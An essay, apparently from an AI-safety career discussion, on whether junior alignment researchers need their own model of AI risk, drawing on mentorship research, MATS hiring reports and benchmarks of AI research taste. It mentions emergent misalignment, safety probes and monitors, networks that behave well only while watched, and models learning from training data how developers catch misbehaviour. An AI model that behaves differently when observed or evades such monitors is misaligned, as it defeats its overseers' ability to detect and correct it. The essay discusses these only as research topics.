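Students who left are more than twice as likely to have made a discovery, even though leaving had no effect on anyone. This gap is about as large as the one for joint papers in Ma and colleagues' data.

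Another problem is that the share of papers a scientist writes with her adviser depends on how long her career lasts. A scientist who writes five papers with her adviser and quits research after ten has a joint share of 50%. If she had continued to 100 papers, those five would be 5%, and she would have had decades longer to win a prize. The published regressions adjust for citations and number of coauthors but list no adjustment for career length. Liénard and colleagues avoid most of this problem by measuring similarity only in papers from before the end of a scientist's training, and in their data, similarity to the mentor helped.

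Prizes depend on who gets credit for ideas as well as on how good the ideas are. Ma and colleagues suggest that writing many joint papers may hurt a scientist by giving the impression that she isn't independent. If so, two scientists with equally good ideas could fare differently because one shared a byline with somebody famous.

The mentor's behaviour may matter as much as the student's. Science's *What matters in a Ph.D. adviser?* (2019) describes research by the economist Sotaro Shibayama, who tracked 791 life scientists with Japanese doctorates and concluded that an overly hands-on adviser can harm a student's later career. A student whose adviser makes every decision may never practise making them. Nanda's version of apprenticeship, in which the newcomer gradually takes over the decisions, is at least designed to avoid this.

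### Outsiders and crowded fields

The best evidence that established scientists hold back new ideas comes from Azoulay and colleagues (2019), who studied what happened to areas of the life sciences after 452 leading scientists died in mid-career. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in those areas. Everyone else published nearly 9% more, and the additional papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. This increase is harder to explain by the newcomers' ability, because the deaths weren't caused by anyone's talent. But the newcomers were outsiders in the sense that they hadn't collaborated with the scientists who died, and many had long experience elsewhere. The finding suggests that alignment might gain from attracting established scientists from other subjects, and gives much less support to the hope that beginners will notice what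 experts miss.

Adding people doesn't reliably add ideas either. Chu and Evans (2021) examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that as a field publishes more, citations concentrate on papers that are already famous, and new work is less likely to displace them. They suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on well-known papers. Alignment is much smaller than the largest of those fields, but a programme that doubles the number of newcomers and gives them all the same reading list could plausibly make the field's best-known agendas harder to displace.

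### Where three results came from

Some recent alignment results had junior researchers among their main authors, and it's possible to trace roughly where the ideas began.

In *38.2*, a short episode of AXRP, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus told Filan (2024) about the local learning coefficient, a number from singular learning theory that roughly measures how complex a solution a network has found. Hoogland and his colleagues used a refined version, which can focus on one part of a network, to find a previously unknown circuit in language models. He had come to alignment from a master's degree in physics and a health-technology startup, and had trained at MATS under Hubinger. Watanabe developed the mathematics, but Murfet, an experienced mathematician from outside alignment, brought the new hypothesis to the field and set the research agenda. Newcomers did much of the work of building an organisation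 around the agenda and testing it on real networks. In 2024, Murfet and the rest of the team extended the main techniques to models with billions of parameters.

Kantamneni and Engels began testing sparse autoencoders as part of their mentor Nanda's research agenda. Many people who had invested in the method still didn't welcome their conclusion. Apprentices can evidently change researchers' minds in a field without offering a rival view of AI risk, provided their mentor wants to know the answer.

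The third began by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues reported "emergent misalignment", in which language models trained only to write insecure code also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The team had originally trained such models to study whether a model can describe its own learned habits. When asked, the models rated themselves as poorly aligned, and the researchers looked into why. No one had predicted the effect from a threat model. But somebody had to decide that the strange ratings were worth a few more experiments, and a person who has thought about how training can go wrong is more likely to do so than one who only follows instructions.

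These three cases are successes that people remember, so they can't show how often newcomers with their own models fail to produce anything. Even in these cases, no beginner worked out a new account of AI risk alone and then derived the result from it.

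## Which reasons hold for junior contributors on established projects

Most people who enter alignment research join a project that somebody else designed. Shah conceded that Bob could work this way, carrying out Alice's research agenda with her as his mentor, and that this would probably do more direct good than a project of his own on robustness or impact regularization.

A mentor changes Shah's calculation. Suppose that regular meetings with Alice would raise Bob's chance of valuable progress on robustness from 1% to 25%, compared with 50% for impact regularization. Robustness would then have to be only twice as valuable, rather than 50 times, for Bob to do better by joining her. Bob thinks Alice is the better judge of what matters, so he can probably accept that robustness is that much more valuable.

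Nanda made a similar distinction in his exchange with Shah. He thought research engineers needed their own model less than people who want to lead research, and that newcomers could form one on the job.

### Two kinds of job

*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, which takes its list of roles mostly from Shah, rates the skills that research leads and research contributors need:

| Role | Research taste | Knowledge of alignment | Programming |
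|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, theoretical work | Extremely strong | Strong | A little |
| Lead, experimental work | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Contributor, experimental work | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |

Theorists need the most taste because they have no experiments to correct them. The table has no row for theoretical contributors because such jobs hardly exist. According to the guide, only one organisation was known to offer them in May 2022.

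Contributors need moderate research taste because nobody can fully separate choosing work from doing it. Job titles don't determine who chooses the work. Google DeepMind has research scientists and research engineers, but an engineer there can lead a project if she convinces her manager that it's worth pursuing. Anthropic and OpenAI give both groups the same title.

### Bob's first year on Alice's team

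Suppose Alice runs an interpretability team that builds probes to warn people when a network stops doing what they want. Bob spends his first year working on one of these probes.

A junior contributor on an established project will work without a supervisor most of the time. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he takes on about eight MATS trainees every six months, puts them in pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. They spend most of their time writing code, which he often doesn't read. He supplies the judgement about priorities and directions, which takes him little time and would be hard for them to replace. In a 40-hour week, each trainee works the other 38 and a half hours without him and makes the smaller decisions.

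| Decision | Who makes it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether probes are worth building at all | Alice | A model of AI risk |
| What the probe should warn about, and who will act on the warning | Alice | A model of AI risk and some knowledge of the company |
| Which simple methods to compare the probe with | Bob | A domain model |
| Whether an improvement is larger than chance | Bob | A domain model |
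| Which odd results to chase | Bob, between meetings | A domain model and Alice's reasons |
| When to tell Alice that something looks wrong | Bob | A domain model and Alice's reasons |
| Whether to end the project | Alice | All of these |

Nanda says a monitor must rarely go off on normal user traffic, and that papers often don't check this. Suppose Bob's probe catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. The probe would catch 95 of them and also flag about 10,000 harmless requests. Bob doesn't need any view about human extinction to work out that more than 99% of the probe's warnings would be false.

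Whether it's a problem depends on what the probe is for. If Alice wants it to watch 1,000 high-stakes actions a day, such as changes that AI agents make to the company's own security settings, it would raise about ten daily false alarms, and one person could check them all. Bob has to know what Alice wants the probe for, but she can tell him in a sentence.

Odd results are harder to handle. The probe might go off whenever a prompt mentions a test, even though the network's answers look fine. A contributor who only wants a high score would try to remove this as noise. One who has heard about networks that behave well only while people are watching would spend a day investigating it. Bob doesn't have to believe such networks are likely, as long as he knows Alice worries about them.

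Bob also has to decide when to report a doubt. With eight weeks of the project left, or about 320 hours, he begins to suspect that the probe is responding to the length of the prompt. Telling Alice takes 15 minutes for each of them. Counting only hours, he should tell her if there is more than about one chance in 640 that he is right and she stops the project. If he keeps quiet, it is more likely because he's afraid of looking foolish, or because the meeting is short and he has ten other doubts. In that case he should bring up the doubts that would end the project if they were correct.

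### The four reasons, applied to Bob

A model of AI risk helps a researcher choose problems, but on this team Alice does most of the choosing. Bob made one large choice, to join her, and for that he needed either his own model or good grounds for trusting someone else's. Some contributors can manage with less than he has. Nanda mentioned a small engineering team at Google DeepMind that speeds up other people's safety research. He thinks a good engineer can have a large impact there without knowing anything about research or machine learning. Such an engineer relies on others to pick experiments worth speeding up.

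Contributors with a domain model can notice when a method fails at its own stated goal, as the trainees who tested sparse autoencoders did, but they need more than that to notice when a method still works but no longer helps. For example, Shah told Wiblin that two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of adding alignment papers and forum posts to models' training data so that the models would be better at helping with alignment research. Opinion has since nearly reversed. Shah would now rather filter this material out, because a model might learn from it how to play a malicious AI, or learn in detail how developers plan to catch a misbehaving one.

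An engineer who knew only that his job was to collect alignment papers could have done it very well for a year and made things worse, and he couldn't have told this from the number of papers. If he had known what they were for, he might have asked what else a model would learn from them. To ask that, he would need at least a rough idea of how an AI system could work against its developers. Of the four reasons, this one applies most strongly to contributors. Even so, Bob is the backup, because Alice knows more about why the work should matter and noticing such problems is part of her job.

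Coming up with new ideas mostly requires a domain model. The discovery of emergent misalignment began when somebody followed up on strange answers, and Bob is far more likely to find something like that than to develop a new account of AI risk. One reader of Nanda and Shah's exchange advised newcomers to work on what people they respect recommend, and then figure out for themselves what is going on in that one piece of the problem.

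The fourth reason, keeping the field from settling on unexamined hypotheses, requires the least of Bob. A field gets most of the benefit from a few dozen people who judge independently, and he has less evidence than most of them. He can do more good by publishing what his probe does and doesn't detect, since a single solid result can break an information cascade. When somebody asks him which agendas look promising, he can say that he is repeating Alice's view. He doesn't need a model of AI risk to do either, though he may need some courage to publish a result that Alice won't like.

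### What employers ask for

MATS has twice asked organisations what kind of researcher they need. It interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others in the winter and spring of 2024. In the resulting report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues sort researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, connectors turn theoretical ideas about AI risk into new lines of research, and amplifiers manage people and projects.

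Most organisations wanted Iterators and few wanted Connectors, although most would make an exception for a Connector with a strong record of good ideas. Small organisations usually form around one Connector's idea and have little use for a second. One author later said that many interviewees had asked for about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Funders also said they would rather see proposals on a few established directions than many speculative new agendas.

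A firm view of AI risk could count against an applicant. Some growing organisations had noticed that people with a strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. For management jobs, they preferred people with good social skills and some familiarity with AI safety over people with strong opinions about strategy.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They still strongly preferred Iterators. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs had shown no consistent trend.

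Both reports synthesise impressions from interviews and were written by an organisation that trains people for these jobs. The second describes itself as not a quantitative study, and MATS hasn't formally checked how well the first one held up. One reader of the 2024 report thought that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ryan Kidd of MATS said hardly anyone hires Connectors because the good ones are already well known and often run their own organisations. The interviews are therefore better evidence about how Bob can get a job than about what the field is missing.

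The preference for people who carry things out fits what Shah told Wiblin about his team at Google DeepMind, where getting obviously useful things into the product is now harder than thinking of them. A change that makes the company's Gemini model safer can also make it slower, or worse at some languages or at following instructions, and somebody has to check for all of these. Research taste still matters, because the same people have to build good tests and avoid tuning the system to pass them, but this kind of taste comes with a domain model.

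### When AI chooses the experiments

The case for Bob's job assumes that teams will keep wanting people to run experiments. The organisations MATS interviewed in 2025 expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They found that experienced engineers get much more out of coding agents than juniors do, because experienced engineers can see when the agent's code is badly designed. Juniors often accept badly designed code that someone has to rewrite later.

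Programming may not be the only part of the job at risk. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, the model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them on a single high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, worked with the same coding agent and time limit but had no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results.

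Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A result that took the expert 40 hours of computing took the model roughly 17. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' attempts cost $9,123. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The experts were still better at telling whether a result was real. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Models also did worse when the goal was vague. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid how they would score the work on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

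None of the classified final submissions, by people or models, contained a component new to the literature. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined published methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% changed a published component. So even experienced researchers mostly recombined existing methods, at least on a fixed problem with a limited budget.

AI is advancing fastest on the decisions that the table assigns to Bob. A team could therefore need fewer people like him, or it could start giving him decisions that Alice now makes.

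Suppose a supervisor has four contributors, each project takes one contributor ten weeks, and she spends two days choosing each project. In a 50-week year, they finish 20 projects, and she spends 40 working days choosing them. If AI agents cut each project to one week, they could finish 200. Choosing those with the same care would take her 400 working days, but she has only 250. She can choose less carefully, leave the choice to an AI model, run fewer projects, or let the contributors choose. If a contributor starts choosing projects, the first reason for having a model of AI risk applies to him too.

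Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In March, he expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within six to twelve months. He thought strategic judgement, which includes updating threat models and deciding what the field should work on, would be automated last. He recommended no longer hiring people mainly for execution. His evidence about strategic judgement was mostly that he hadn't heard anyone claim to have automated it.

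### Choosing a threat model and choosing an experiment

If choosing experiments and choosing threat models are the same skill, AI models that choose experiments better than experts will soon choose threat models better too, and Bob's years of experiments will prepare him to choose threat models himself. *TastyBench* separates the two skills, calling the choice of which problem to work on strategic taste and the choice of how to approach it tactical taste. TasteVal tests only tactical taste. Its tasks come with a goal and usually a score, and Jaffe and Sherburn say it doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

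People get much more practice at some research skills than at others. Nanda says that a programmer learns within minutes or hours whether code works. Feedback on the design of an experiment can take days or weeks, and feedback on the choice of a project can take months. A contributor who designs one experiment a week might get 50 lessons a year in experiment design and two or three in choosing projects, but may get no feedback on whether a threat model is right about systems that nobody has built yet.

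A test of AI models suggests that a model can be good at one of the two kinds of judgement without being good at the other. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as guessing, although it had roughly matched the experts on the four TasteVal tasks mentioned above before Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring.

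With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. The test also rewards agreement with experienced researchers, so anyone who saw a flaw that all of them had missed would lose marks. The researchers' own preferences matched only 53% of the time at first, and 68% after each had discussed the proposals with a partner, counting only preferences they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with people from a different discussion, so the higher figure doesn't just reflect people giving way to their partners. Some early disagreements came from misreading a proposal.

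Both tests are about experiments, and threat models are further removed from what they measure. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that experimental alignment work looks like normal science, which people are fairly good at evaluating, while conceptual work is harder to evaluate because people can do little except think about it. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's authors doubted that improving at one hard-to-check kind of research judgement readily improves others.

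All this evidence is about AI models, and people may differ. Still, Bob could probably become very good at designing experiments while his judgement about threat models hardly improves. The reverse is also a danger. According to yams and colleagues, most Connectors know enough to design and run experiments themselves, and some people build models of AI risk that no current experiment could change.

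### From contributor to lead

How much of a model Bob will need later depends on what he wants to lead. To run a project inside Alice's agenda, he needs strong research taste and a good understanding of why she wants the project. He could get both from years of work with her. According to yams and colleagues, experienced Iterators often fit well in jobs meant for Connectors, though some Iterators never lead a team. They include Chris Olah among their examples of Iterators, and *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* names him as someone who set a good new research agenda, so a talent for experiments evidently doesn't rule out setting one.

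Setting a new agenda, by contrast, takes strong taste and "end-to-end thinking" about alignment, according to the career guide, which calls this a high bar. It's hard to see how anyone could choose a direction for other people without an account of what the work should prevent. A contributor who never forms such an account could still end up in charge, because promotions depend on who is available. A few months after Nanda joined Google DeepMind, his team's lead stepped down and he took over. He had already spent years asking how safety work was supposed to matter, but a less curious person could have been promoted the same way.

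Contributor jobs don't leave much room for this kind of learning. According to the guide, a research engineer can gradually become a lead, but has less time for research along the way than a doctoral student. Nanda, who has no doctorate and is glad of it, still thinks a PhD is often a better place to learn to set an agenda, because students can usually work on whatever they like. Employers also have trouble spotting the skill. Some told MATS that a three-month training project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

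Bob can put off the larger question for the first few months. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about research taste and to learn the skills with quick feedback first, relying on a mentor for the rest. But if Bob waits for an offer to lead something before he starts building his own model, he will probably be too late. In late 2025, employers expected junior execution jobs to last another two to five years, which means until sometime between late 2027 and late 2030. At Nanda's four hours a week, a model like Shah's would take Bob about two and a half years, so if he started in December 2026, he would finish in the middle of 2029.

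Bob can begin with something small. Shah suggested that people in less technical jobs should understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions. He had also considered a harder test, describing an experiment that would show an AI system with a goal pursuing something useful for almost any goal, such as gathering resources. The description must be detailed enough for a programmer to build the experiment today. Bob could try writing one in an afternoon and ask Alice what he got wrong.

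MATS recommends that researchers learn which threat models are plausible, which agendas address them and what those agendas assume. Bob can practise on his own team whenever a project ends, by writing down what he would do next and why before Alice announces her choice, and then comparing the two. Over a few years he would have a record of when they disagreed and how her choices turned out, which may be the best feedback he can get on his own judgement.
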